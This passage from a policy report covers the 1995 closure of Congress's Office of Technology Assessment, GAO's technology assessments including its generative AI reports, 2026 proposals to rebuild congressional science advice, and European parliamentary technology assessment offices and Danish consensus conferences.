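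The Heritage Foundation's position had changed too. In April 1995, David Mason told appropriators on its behalf that OTA did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies. He still wanted Congress to abolish it, because closing one of Congress's own agencies would give Republicans the moral authority to make deep cuts elsewhere. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, conclude that the symbolic value of closing OTA mattered far more than complaints about missile defense or bias.

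Closing OTA was probably meant more to set an example than to save money. Packard called his bill important "in a symbolic sense", and OTA accounted for only about 1% of spending on the legislative branch. The bill was already about $26 million below its spending limit, so the House could have kept OTA at its full $22 million and stayed within it. Some Democrats also thought Congress should set an example, and Harry Reid of Nevada called OTA a "luxury". Lee Hamilton, an Indiana Democrat, praised the downsizing of the support agencies in *Congressional Reform* (Hamilton 1995), but he had just voted to keep a smaller OTA, so he should not count as a supporter of closing it.

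Republicans wanted to eliminate an entire agency for its symbolic value. GAO lost 895 jobs between 1994 and 1996, more than four times OTA's staff, but those cuts made a less memorable announcement. Symbolism does not explain why Republicans chose OTA in particular, or why so few members of Congress outside OTA's circle objected.

Goldman argues that OTA closed because too few members ever used it. She draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice influences decisions only if people consider it credible, legitimate and relevant to what they have to decide, and that improving one of these qualities usually weakens the others. On her account, OTA became credible and legitimate but never relevant enough.

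OTA received more requests than it could handle, and its work on polygraphs was clearly relevant. But the requests came through committee chairs, who became OTA's main supporters. The 1994 election removed them from their posts, and about a third of the members were new. Blair thinks this turnover mattered more than the missile defense dispute. He said the new members did not know what OTA was and did not care. He also blames OTA's slow reports.

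Bimber's account of neutrality may also help explain the closure. OTA had avoided making enemies among the many powerful committee chairs, which was sensible while the chairs ran Congress but less useful once Gingrich had moved power from the committees to the leadership. An agency that avoids taking sides may also have no supporters who consider its survival essential.

Five senators could have reversed the Senate vote by changing sides, so several of these causes may each have been decisive. Most likely, Republican leaders wanted a symbolic cut and OTA had too narrow a base of support to resist. The belief that OTA was biased probably lost it some votes, mainly among members who had never dealt with it. The claim of duplication looks more like a justification than a cause, because the same bill gave OTA's supposed replacements no money to do its work.

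### Advice on AI in a Congress divided within its parties

An even split between the parties was OTA's main protection against bias, but it would protect an office advising on AI less well because both parties are divided on the subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had championed the ban, and other Republicans, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, had fought it. In 2024 Nancy Pelosi opposed a California AI safety bill by Scott Wiener, a fellow San Francisco Democrat. The members of a board of six Republicans and six Democrats could all favour rapid development, or all want to slow it down. Congressional leaders would have to consider members' views on AI as well as their party when making appointments.

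Such divisions strengthen the case for offering options rather than recommendations. Recommending that Congress override state AI laws would anger part of each party, while an account of what would follow from either choice could be useful to everyone. The divisions might even make accusations of bias less dangerous, since an office attacked by some Republicans could hope for support from others. But it would be unwise to rely on this, because members would probably side with their parties again if a president adopted a large AI program as a personal cause, as Reagan did with missile defense.

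Avoiding recommendations also does not protect an office from arguments about facts. OTA's worst dispute began with a judgment about whether a technology would work. An office studying AI would often have to make similar judgments, for example about whether a company's safeguards stop people from misusing its model. A company whose reputation depended on those safeguards would probably object to a finding that they failed, even if the report recommended nothing.

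The polygraph review is a better model for such findings than Carter's paper. OTA gave the error rates, explained which uses the evidence supported, and left the decision about a ban to Congress. For an AI study, the office should also agree in advance on how to handle trade secrets and include at least one reviewer known to favour the technology.

It would be harder to give ordinary members a reason to defend the office. Warner explains that, in practice, any member could already ask OTA for a briefing or a background paper, though not for a full assessment. But Carter's study, which caused OTA's most damaging fight, was a background paper published at the request of two senators who did not chair a committee. Background papers were the product most open to ordinary members and the one the Board supervised least. A new office could reduce this risk by using quick briefings mainly to explain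 work that outsiders had already reviewed, and by sending any new and contentious finding to reviewers before a member could quote it at a hearing.

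## GAO's assessments and the bills to rebuild an office in Congress

For six years after OTA closed, Congress did little to test Ron Packard's claim that its other agencies could do the same work. Then it paid its auditor, GAO, to do one technology assessment as a pilot. GAO still does technology assessments, so anyone who wants a new OTA has to explain why GAO's work isn't enough.

### From a pilot to a permanent team

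GAO published the pilot in November 2002, after consulting 35 outside experts. It assessed the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints and face recognition, for border security. GAO estimated that visas with biometrics would cost $1.3 billion to $2.9 billion to introduce and $0.7 billion to $1.5 billion a year after that. Congress had already ordered biometric visas in a law passed in May 2002, so the study came too late to inform that decision, though it could still help members decide how to pay for the policy.

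Congress was more willing to support such studies than to fund them. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO asked for $545,000 for fiscal 2005, enough for four staff and one assessment a year. The House rejected an amendment that would have spent $30 million on a centre for the work. The Senate Appropriations Committee told GAO to assess only issues of national scope that the leaders of both chambers wanted studied, which was a stricter test than OTA's preference for broad and bipartisan interest.

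Congress gave GAO $2.5 million for technology assessment in fiscal 2008. The Senate committee said that it had decided against a separate office because of budget constraints, and that GAO's objective, fact-based style suited the job. GAO published 16 technology assessments from 2002 to April 2020, fewer than one a year, whereas OTA had started about 20 projects a year.

In 2019, at Congress's urging, GAO founded a larger unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. It began with 49 people, and GAO planned to expand it to between 100 and 140 if Congress asked for enough work. According to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the unit now has more than 100 staff. That is about half the size of OTA, but the comparison overstates GAO's capacity for technology assessment, because the same people also audit federal science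 programs, write guides to estimating the cost of engineering projects, and run a laboratory that develops new tools for auditors.

The unit's budget is harder to establish. A 2026 draft bill would require GAO to list it separately, which suggests that GAO does not do so now. GAO as a whole received about $812 million in fiscal 2025 and employed about 3,500 people, or roughly $230,000 per employee. At that rate, a unit of 100 people would cost about $23 million a year, though specialists may cost more than the average auditor.

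### What GAO could find out about generative AI

GAO has used the unit to study generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. Its *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* (October 2024) describes how companies prepare their models for release. Developers run standard tests and have teams try to make the model misbehave. They acknowledge that a model can still give false or biased answers or be compromised by an attack. GAO relied largely on interviews with developers and what they had published about their own models, and did not test an unreleased model itself. A committee could use the report to learn what testing before deployment usually involves, but would learn very little about how the next model would affect people.

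A second assessment, *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (April 2025), is closer to what OTA used to do. GAO asked how much energy and water the technology used, how it might harm people, and what policymakers could do. It relied mainly on published research and interviews. It found that companies generally did not report details of their energy and water use, and that most existing estimates covered only the energy needed to train a model. GAO could not establish what share of data centres' electricity went to generative AI. It quoted a forecast by the International Energy Agency that data centres' share of American electricity demand would rise from about 4% in 2022 to 6% in 2026, only a year after the assessment was published.

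GAO listed five risks to people: unsafe systems, loss of privacy, weak cybersecurity, unintentional bias and lack of accountability. All five are real, but anyone who had followed the subject would have named them, and jobs do not have a separate heading. GAO explained that it could say little for certain because the technology was changing quickly and private developers did not disclose some key technical information.

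GAO's policy options included making no changes, improving data collection and reporting, encouraging more efficient technology, and promoting existing voluntary frameworks for managing AI risks. The reporting option is the strongest because it addresses what GAO could not find out. If Congress required developers to report their energy and water use, the next assessment could be much better. Promoting the frameworks is a weaker option because a committee would want to know whether companies that follow them cause less harm, and GAO lacked the evidence to answer that.

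In September 2025 GAO published a "spotlight" on AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Spotlights are two-page introductions that end with questions for policymakers instead of worked-out options. This one reported that the best agent in one study had completed about 30% of the tasks in a simulated software company. The spotlight was early compared with legislation, as OTA's study of office monitoring had been, but companies had already begun selling agents.

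None of these three documents assessed the likely effects of a system before its release. GAO's staff would probably have found that difficult even if Congress had asked for it, because GAO has strong rights to see federal agencies' records but no general right to see a private company's.

### Restarting OTA without a new law

Congress could bring back OTA without passing a new statute to create it. Congress normally authorizes an agency and then appropriates money for it. In 1995 it stopped appropriating money for OTA but left the authorization in place. Besides restoring the funding, Congress would have to appoint a new Board and a new outside advisory council before OTA could work as the 1972 Act intended.

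Supporters have repeatedly asked for $6 million to restart OTA. In 2019 the House put that sum in its spending bill for fiscal 2020, but Congress left it out of the final law. Takano (2024), in *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano (CA-39)*, asked House appropriators for the same amount to restore the "already authorized" office. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked again, but OTA still has no funding.

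The $6 million request is small for an office like OTA, whose last full budget would be about $45 million in today's dollars. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. A full OTA assessment cost about $1 million in 1995, or some $2 million now, so $6 million would pay for about three and leave no money for anything else. OTA started with $2 million in fiscal 1974, but that would be about $13 million today. The request makes more sense as a way to get an office open, after which its supporters could argue for more money.

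### Three proposals from 2026

On October 29, 2026, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and four colleagues introduced a bill to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. The sponsors give their reasons in a press release from U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026). Beyer and Bill Foster of Illinois mention AI. Sean Casten, also of Illinois, worries that Congress may have funded "less useful dead ends" while neglecting technologies with far more potential. Members had much the same worry in 1963, when they were approving research budgets that they could not evaluate.

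Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the bill would require answers to members' questions within two weeks. It would also let the office borrow scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research groups for up to a year.

Takano's earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), shows how the sponsors wanted such an office to work. It kept the twelve-member Board but gave the minority leaders a joint say in appointing it. Any member of Congress could ask for an assessment, and the Board would review the request. The office could give briefings and help draft bills without going to the Board, as long as it relied on existing research and its staff's expertise. That limit is a sensible response to the dispute over Ashton Carter's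 missile defense paper, which contained new and contentious findings that the Board had never reviewed.

The 2023 bill also required the office to carry out equal numbers of assessments for members of each party, as far as practicable. The rule is meant to show fairness, but if Democrats made 30 good requests and Republicans made five, the office would have to turn down most of the Democrats' requests or depart from the rule. The bill did not specify how to count joint requests, the kind OTA had preferred.

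The two other proposals come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to study biotechnology's effect on national security. The commission concluded in 2025 that Congress needed permanent scientific staff, and in 2026 it released two draft bills. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would give GAO's existing unit a basis in law. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a congressional science adviser with a small office. The table compares the three proposals. Its entries for the Congressional Office of Technology's Board and rule on requests come from the 2023 version.

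| | Congressional Office of Technology (H.R. 10946) | Tech FUTURES Act (draft) | Tech CONNECT Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Board of 12 members of Congress, split evenly by party (2023 version) | Head of GAO, who appoints the unit's director | One adviser, appointed for five years by the Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore |
| Who may request work | Any member or committee (2023 version) | Any member or committee | Any member or committee |
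| Response time | Two weeks for questions | No deadline | No deadline |
| Staffing | May include outside experts on leave for up to a year | GAO's existing unit, plus fellows for up to two years | No number set; adviser and deputy come from GAO's unit and the Congressional Research Service |
| Funding | No sum named | $13.4 million a year authorized for ten years | No sum named |
| Status | Introduced October 29, 2026 | Seeking sponsors in July 2026 | Seeking sponsors in July 2026 |

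The 2023 text contains neither the two-week deadline nor the one-year limit on borrowed staff, so the sponsors have revised it and may have changed other terms too. Most of OTA's full assessments took more than a year. Under the one-year limit, an engineer on leave from an AI company could answer questions and advise on a study, but would usually have to leave before it was published.

The Tech FUTURES draft takes much of its language from the law that governs the Congressional Research Service, so the first duty it gives GAO's unit is to analyse assessments and recommendations that the president or an executive agency has sent to Congress. A private company's AI system would not reach the unit by that route. But the draft also requires the unit to scan for important trends, and it allows members, committees or the unit's own director to start a study.

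Another clause bars the unit's fellows from publishing "commercially valuable information". AI companies might talk more freely to fellows bound by it. But almost anything worth knowing about an unreleased model is commercially valuable, so a strict reading would leave the fellows with little to publish.

The draft bill only authorizes $13.4 million a year, although the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology writes in its summary that the bill "would appropriate" that amount. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, and it has left OTA authorized but unfunded for 30 years. At GAO's average cost per employee, $13.4 million would support about 58 people, fewer than the unit already has. The commission may have intended the sum as an addition to current spending, but the draft does not make that clear.

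Under Tech CONNECT, the adviser would assess scientific questions for members, arrange monthly briefings with technology leaders, and help committees recruit specialists. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology describes the office as a hub that would direct most questions to GAO or the Research Service and do its own research only when neither was suitable. The adviser would be more exposed to politics than OTA's director was, because the Speaker and the president pro tempore normally belong to their chamber's majority party, and either chamber could remove the adviser by its own resolution.

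Both drafts contain incorrect cross-references. Tech FUTURES sets the period of funding by referring to a subsection that contains no date. Tech CONNECT gives congressional leaders 90 days to carry out the paragraph on removing the adviser instead of the one on appointing them. These mistakes are easy to fix, but they suggest that no congressional office had yet taken up the drafts.

Takano's bill is further along but still unlikely to pass. When Will wrote about it on November 2, Congress had about two months left to pass it before it would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. Earlier versions did not advance. Republican support has varied. *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from the Center for Study of Responsive Law (CSRL), which Ralph Nader founded, reports 51 co-sponsors for the 2019 bill, including Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican. The 2023 House bill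 had 11, all Democrats, though Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, helped introduce an identical bill in the Senate. The 2026 bill started with one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. His support may matter more than a single vote because he also co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act, which would govern frontier models.

### A new office or a larger GAO

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of whether it needed a separate body for scientific advice. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments on management, published the study in October 2019. The study found that Congress needed more expertise and was losing what it had. The number of committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings, where members and staff learn about a subject, by 63% between the Congresses of 1979–80 and 2015–16.

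The Academy recommended strengthening both GAO and the Research Service and adding a congressional science adviser, an idea that Tech CONNECT takes up. The Academy wanted the adviser to scan for future developments and lead a council to keep the agencies from duplicating each other's work. The commission's drafts assign the scanning to GAO's unit instead and leave out the council.

This study is weak evidence against a new OTA, though people who favour GAO often cite it. The Academy's panel said afterwards that it had not evaluated whether to re-establish the office, because Congress had spent nearly two decades building up GAO. Michael McCord, a panel member, told Congress that it would be incorrect to think the panel considered a new OTA a terrible idea. He questioned whether support for one would last, since Congress had "consistently" chosen not to have one. That is a fair point about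 politics, but it does not show which arrangement would produce better assessments.

The best argument for enlarging GAO is that its technology assessment unit already exists, with staff, regular funding and procedures for reviewing its work that a new office would have to establish. Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists, who supports a new office, writes that OTA needed most of a decade to earn its credibility. Frontier AI could change a great deal in that time. A unit inside a large agency is also a less tempting symbolic target than a small agency that Congress can abolish outright. Even so, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's own budget by almost half in 2025. Congress did not adopt the cut, but it would have made it very hard for GAO to keep 100 people working on technology.

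The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* argues for a separate office on the grounds that GAO mainly evaluates existing programs and the Research Service has to answer questions on every subject before Congress, so neither is free to do long studies of emerging technology. This description of GAO is somewhat out of date, because the unit founded in 2019 has that job. But the Academy itself advised GAO to change its organization and operating policies to suit technology assessment, which suggests that an auditor's procedures do not fit the work very well. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the unit was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

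Supporters of a new office also worry about who is advising Congress in the meantime. Kate Kohn, in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), complains that lobbyists for AI companies are circulating draft bills among members who lack the expertise to judge them. According to Transformer, Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million on lobbying in 2025, the same amount that Takano wants for restarting OTA. Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though not all of that was about AI. This is a good argument for giving Congress more expertise of its own, but it supports putting that expertise in GAO as much as in a new office.

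The two options differ more clearly in how they are governed. A single official, whom the president appoints for 15 years with the Senate's consent, runs GAO. OTA had a Board on which each party could block the other, and Goldman thinks such shared control would lead both parties to trust the evidence. The Board could also subpoena companies. The 2023 bill would have kept that power, but neither of the commission's drafts gives anyone the power to demand information from a private developer. For assessing an AI system before its release, this may be the most important difference among the proposals, even if an evenly divided Board would seldom agree to issue a subpoena.

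A separate office is therefore worth having if Congress will pay for one of a reasonable size. At GAO's average cost per employee, $6 million would employ about 26 people. If each of the 541 members and delegates asked one question a year, the office would get about ten a week. If each answer took one person two and a half weeks, the staff would have no time left for assessments. If Congress will spend only $6 million, it would probably get more by giving the money to GAO's unit and asking for one study of AI systems not yet on sale.

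## Parliamentary offices outside the United States

Congress has been choosing between reviving OTA and enlarging a unit at GAO, but other parliaments use arrangements that neither side has proposed. Members of the Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament, debated a German OTA as early as 1973 (Grunwald 2026, in *Science Advice to Parliaments*). Germany did not create an office for years, and France, Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all had one first. In 1990 several of these bodies founded a network, European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA), to share methods and results.

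| Office | Created | Who chooses the topics | Who writes the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), UK | 1989 | Its staff, after consulting a board of members and scientists | Its staff and visiting PhD students |
| Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) | 1990 | The Bundestag's research committee, by consensus | A research institute under contract |
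| Parliamentary Office for Scientific and Technological Assessment (OPECST), France | 1983 | Committees and leaders of both chambers | Deputies and senators |
| Science and technology panel of the European Parliament (STOA) | 1987 | A panel of members | Mostly outside researchers |
| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | 1986 | Its own board | Its own staff |

### A small staff inside parliament

Bennett (2026), in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, describes in detail POST, which he runs. It has 13 permanent staff and serves both the Commons and the Lords. Members, committees, the staff and the board all suggest topics. The staff check that nobody else in parliament is doing the same work, then rank the suggestions, partly by whether a briefing would be ready in time for an expected debate or bill. They take a shortlist to the board, whose members from the two houses roughly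 reflect the balance of the parties.

A full briefing, called a POSTnote, takes three to six months. POST invites contributions from anyone with relevant expertise, usually for six to eight weeks. A PhD student on a 13-week fellowship then reads the literature, interviews up to 15 people and finishes a draft by the eighth week. Two colleagues check it for balance. Outside reviewers, including the government department or regulator concerned, have ten working days to comment. The main text cannot exceed 3,600 words. POST gives no conclusions or recommendations of its own. OTA took 27 months to deliver *The Electronic Supervisor*, but it commissioned new research for that study, which would not be possible in 13 weeks.

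About 30 students a year each spend 13 weeks at POST. Together they provide seven and a half years of work, nearly as much as POST's eight permanent research staff, and outside research bodies pay for them. Congress could copy this arrangement cheaply, but a student who did 15 interviews would learn only what the developer chose to disclose about an unreleased AI model.

Bennett counts 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and library briefings that cited POST's research from January to July 2025. The library briefings are weak evidence of influence, because the House of Commons Library's staff are POST's colleagues and may cite a POST briefing that no member has read. A debate on AI in schools, in which three members cited POST, is better evidence. Committees also use POST's briefings to define terms and decide what to investigate. These examples show that people in parliament find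 POST useful, but not that it has changed a law.

### A research institute under contract

A research institute that is now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run TAB for the Bundestag from the start, so TAB's staff do not work for the Bundestag itself. According to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*, the Bundestag signed a contract with what was then the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre in August 1990 for a three-year trial, and decided in March 1993 to make the office permanent. The Bundestag now puts the work out to tender every five years.

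About every 18 months, the Bundestag's committees and parliamentary groups submit 40 to 50 topics, from which the research committee chooses around 12. It must do so by consensus. The governing parties have a majority on every committee, and Grunwald, who heads TAB, says the rule stops them from suppressing topics the opposition wants. A consensus rule alone cannot do that, because the majority can also refuse consent. It probably works because the committee approves the topics as a package, so the majority cannot get its own studies without accepting some of the opposition's. OTA's Board authorized projects one at a time, but it could have approved them as a package too.

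The contract also has to protect TAB from its operator, a large research institution with interests of its own. Under its terms, the head of TAB does not take instructions from the institute's management. A study of nuclear fusion was a good test of that independence, because Karlsruhe is one of Germany's main centres of fusion research. In January 2025 TAB reported that there was no significant contribution in sight from fusion to Germany's energy transition or climate goals.

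For 2024 and 2025, TAB's activity report lists eight full assessments, six compact studies and 18 ten-page briefs on new trends (TAB, 2026). Like OTA, TAB sets out options and leaves the choice to politicians. The research committee must approve each assessment, but approval means only that TAB has done what the Bundestag commissioned. This step can cause delays. After the early election of February 2025, the members who oversee TAB did not resume their monthly meetings until September, and they took up several finished reports only later.

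Grunwald gives examples of TAB's direct influence. After a TAB study of nanotechnology, the Bundestag called on the government in 2003 to fund research into the health risks of nanomaterials. A study of long power blackouts led the authorities to review civil protection. Christian Democrats gave a TAB study of summer time to the European Parliament, which voted in 2019 to end the twice-yearly clock change. Grunwald describes this as abolition, but the change depended on an agreement among the member states. The example is therefore better evidence that politicians read the study than that the study changed anything.

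TAB's website had about 50,000 visitors in 2024 and more than 75,000 in 2025, and 25 publications accounted for half of all downloads. TAB acknowledges that such figures cannot show how closely anyone read the publications.

### Politicians as authors, and an institute for the public

In France, OPECST's members, 18 deputies and 18 senators, write its reports themselves with the help of a small staff. When the directors of EPTA's member offices met in Angers in 2025, three French parliamentarians presented OPECST's work on nuclear energy, research integrity and plastic pollution (TAB, *EPTA Directors' Meeting in Angers, France*, 2025). Full reports often take a year or more, and since 2018 OPECST has also published notes of about four pages.

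OPECST's authors sit in parliament, so they can turn a report into a law. The deputy Christian Bataille wrote its 1990 report on radioactive waste, and a 1991 law, still known by his name, adopted much of what he had proposed. This is a clearer case of influence than any from POST or TAB. Unusually, OPECST's authors can also ask for the powers of a parliamentary committee of inquiry for up to six months if they meet resistance. Those powers could in principle extend to a private AI developer such as Mistral, in Paris.

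But OPECST makes recommendations, and the legislators who write its reports have to please voters and party leaders. In Washington, where some conservatives suspected OTA of working for Edward Kennedy, a report by a senator would persuade few people in the other party. STOA is a compromise in which members of the European Parliament choose the subjects and outside researchers write most of the studies.

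The Rathenau Institute has the loosest link to politics of the five. It belongs to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences and addresses the public as well as parliament. It is free to choose its own subjects, which suits it to early warning. One of its current projects, listed by EPTA, is called "Does convenience serve people?", a question that a committee chair working on a bill would be unlikely to ask. The drawback is that parliament may not be looking for its findings. Parliament does sometimes seek its advice, however. In 2014 the Dutch Senate called for the institute's advice on the ethics of digital technology, and the resulting report appeared in 2017.

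### The Danish consensus conference

The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament set up in the 1980s, was better known abroad than any of these offices. Its best-known method was the consensus conference, in which a small panel of lay citizens questions experts and writes a joint report. Sclove describes the procedure in detail.

The Danish Board first chose a subject that parliament would soon have to deal with, aiming for one broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. It appointed a steering committee, which might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher and a trade unionist. Then it advertised in newspapers or wrote to about 2,000 people at random, asking volunteers to send a one-page letter about themselves. From the 100 to 200 who replied, it picked about 15 people from varied backgrounds who knew little about the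 subject and had no particular interest in it.

The panel met for two preparatory weekends. At the first, a neutral facilitator helped the panel discuss a background paper and begin drafting questions. The Danish Board used these questions to choose the experts, who included specialists in ethics and representatives of industry, unions or environmental groups. At the second weekend, the panel read more and refined its questions. The experts then prepared short answers in plain language.

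A four-day public meeting in the parliament building followed. On the first day each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second the panel cross-examined the experts, sent them away and started writing. It wrote through the third day, recording what it agreed on and where it remained divided. On the last day the experts could comment only to correct factual errors, and the panel presented its report to the press.

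Each panelist spent about eight days on the conference, about 120 in total. A conference probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars at most, including staff time, compared with about $1 million for a full OTA assessment. It was also faster, since participatory exercises generally take two to twelve months. But this comparison is too favorable to the conference, because the panel relied on research that others had already paid for.

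The reports were often more subtle than a poll could be. In 1992 a panel considered genetically engineered animals, which farmers were not yet using. The panel worried that patents would encourage people to treat animals as mere objects, and that altered animals might displace wild species. But it saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping engineered cows in a fenced field. This is encouraging for assessing AI before its release, because the panelists had to say which uses they would accept and why, not predict how the technology would develop.

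According to Sclove, conferences in the late 1980s influenced parliament to limit genetic screening by employers and insurers and to ban the irradiation of all foods except dry spices. He also cites a 1991 European Commission study which found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their country's biotechnology policy. The laws are fairly good evidence, but the study is weaker because Denmark differed from its neighbours in many other ways, and Sclove has spent much of his career promoting the method.

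A panel of 15 people is more useful for finding out what concerns people have than for estimating how common those concerns are. If one person in ten has a particular worry, a random group of 15 has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of including at least one such person. As an opinion poll, the same group would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Danish panels were not random samples, because their members had volunteered.

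At least 16 other countries have tried the method. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* records that POST co-sponsored the method's first two uses in Britain, on genetically modified foods and radioactive waste.

### The dispute over lay citizens at OTA

The Danish example gave OTA's critics in the United States a new argument, because OTA had never asked a group of ordinary citizens for its judgment. The Congressional Research Service lists too little public input among the common complaints about the agency, and Sclove makes the same criticism at length.

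According to Sclove, OTA's managers and staff often replied that their methods were already participatory, because organized groups regularly advised on studies and reviewed drafts. Sclove answers that a group's representatives mostly raise the concerns the group exists to defend. He imagines OTA studying air conditioning, window screens, private cars and suburban streets without sidewalks. The consumer advocate would ask about cost and safety, the union official about wages, and the environmentalist about pollution. None of them would be likely to mention that neighbours might stop talking to one another.

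Joseph Coates described much the same effect of television in 1971 without a lay panel, so Sclove's example does not prove that the study would need one. An imaginative analyst can think of such an effect. The risk is that the staff will later leave it out and nobody on the panel will have a reason to object. OTA's caution made this more likely. Sclove quotes a former OTA project director who said in 1993 that the staff "are not risk takers".

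OTA also heard from more ordinary people than its critics suggest. For *The Electronic Supervisor*, its contractors gathered the views of about 400 workers. OTA used these views as evidence about monitoring, but it did not explain its policy options to the workers and ask which they would choose, as a Danish conference would have done.

A better reply from OTA's defenders would be that citizens elect members of Congress to make value judgments for them, and nobody elected the 15 volunteers on a panel. This is a good argument against letting a panel decide, but the Danish panels only gave advice. Members might represent people better if they knew what those people thought after studying the subject for a week. Ordinary polls can't measure this, because most respondents have never had a reason to think about the subject.

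So the critics were right that OTA lacked something useful, but lay panels would have improved some of its studies much more than others. A panel could have added little to OTA's review of whether polygraphs detect lies, but a good deal to the question of whether employers should be allowed to use them. A study of AI and junior office jobs would raise both kinds of question. Economists would have to estimate how many jobs might disappear, while a panel that included job seekers and bank customers could say whether they would accept an AI system deciding who gets an interview or a loan.

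### Why the Danish and Flemish offices lost their funding

In September 2009 the Danish Board coordinated a discussion of climate policy in which about 4,000 people in 38 countries took part on the same day. Two years later a newly elected Danish government dropped the Board's grant, roughly 10 million kroner a year, from the 2012 budget. The staff carried on as a private foundation funded by commissions and research grants. EPTA's *Organisational rules* define members as European organizations that carry out studies on behalf of parliaments, and the network now lists Denmark only as an associate.

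The Flemish Parliament in Belgium closed its own Institute Society and Technology at the end of 2012, after about a dozen years. Both decisions came while European governments were cutting spending after the financial crisis, and both appear to have been meant to save money. Neither seems to have followed a dispute over a particular report, which OTA's history might have led one to expect. But the sums were too small for saving money to be the whole explanation. Probably few politicians in either place thought they would miss the office. Consensus conferences reached their audience through newspapers and local debates, which helped public discussion but gave individual members little reason to defend the budget.

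Most of the offices that survived are part of a larger organization, which explains their survival better than the source of their money does. POST is part of the House of Commons research service, TAB is part of a big research institute, and the Rathenau Institute is part of a national academy. OPECST's members would have to vote to abolish their own positions. OTA, the Danish Board and the Flemish institute were small, separate bodies, each with a budget line that somebody could delete. Both groups include an office funded by a ministry (Rathenau and the Danish Board) and one belonging to a parliament (POST and the Flemish institute).

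There is at least one exception, the Norwegian Board of Technology. It is also a small, separate body, created in 1999 partly on the Danish model, and it was active enough to host EPTA's conference in 2024. Still, if survival is the main concern, the pattern favours putting an American office inside GAO or the Congressional Research Service.

### What the European offices have published on AI

EPTA's members usually write one joint report a year. They covered generative AI in 2023. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024) dealt with elections, public debate, the use of AI by parliaments and governments, and democratic control of the technology. Twenty members contributed to the 2025 report, which was about energy (EPTA, 2025), and the 2026 conference was about urban transport. Recent European work on AI has therefore come mainly from individual offices.

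POST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (December 2025) covers how British workplaces use AI and how it affects job opportunities and working conditions. In June 2026 POST published a shorter paper on using AI to protect computer systems from attack. In 2024 and 2025 TAB published briefs on AI in the creative industries, in the diagnosis of rare cancers and in football, as well as a compact study of software that analyses data about public employees.

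TAB's compact study of deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, sound or video made with AI) shows what these offices do well. TAB asked how deepfakes affect trust, legal certainty and the way people handle information, and which rules or technical measures could limit abuse without holding back innovation. It found that deepfakes do harm in many areas but also have good uses, for example in education and entertainment. It then examined gaps in the law and discussed what engineers, the state and civil society could each do. TAB presented the study to the research committee in December 2025.

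The study dealt only with systems already in use. By TAB's account, the first deepfakes had appeared in 2017, eight years earlier. The delay let TAB compare harm that had already happened with existing law and list the legal gaps, which a committee can act on. But by 2025 the tools were cheap and widespread. The Bundestag could still punish misuse or require labels, but it could no longer influence whether anyone released the tools.

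These offices are willing to study technologies that nobody uses yet. TAB's fusion study was about power stations that do not exist, and in the same two years it assessed gene drives, which spread altered genes through wild populations. But fusion scientists publish much of their work and take decades to make progress, whereas an AI developer keeps its next model confidential and may release it within months. TAB's closest work to a study of AI's future dangers is a project, unfinished as of May 2026, on whether AI combined with biotechnology could help to spread biological weapons.

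The work on AI agents shows how long a full study can take. In May 2025 the Austrian Academy of Sciences gave Austria's parliament a six-page brief on agents, ITA's *KI-Agenten* (2025), written with the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB. On June 24, 2026, the Bundestag's research committee approved a TAB study of agents, one of 12 new projects chosen from about 50 proposals. TAB plans to complete all 12 by the end of 2027, more than two years after companies began selling agents.

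## Assessing research while it is still under way

A parliamentary office that worked much faster than TAB would still report to legislators, who do not design the technology. Since the 1980s, some scholars have argued for assessing a technology during its development instead and giving the findings to the people who are still deciding what to build.

### Constructive technology assessment

The oldest version of this idea comes from the Netherlands, where in 1984 the government asked for technology assessment that would inform decisions throughout a technology's development. Arie Rip and Johan Schot worked out much of the theory of this approach, called constructive technology assessment. It brings users, citizens, environmental groups and regulators into the design process at the start and keeps them involved as the design changes. Schot (2001), in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology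 Development*, points out that expert studies and participatory methods usually examine options that have already been designed, so they can influence policy but seldom the technology itself.

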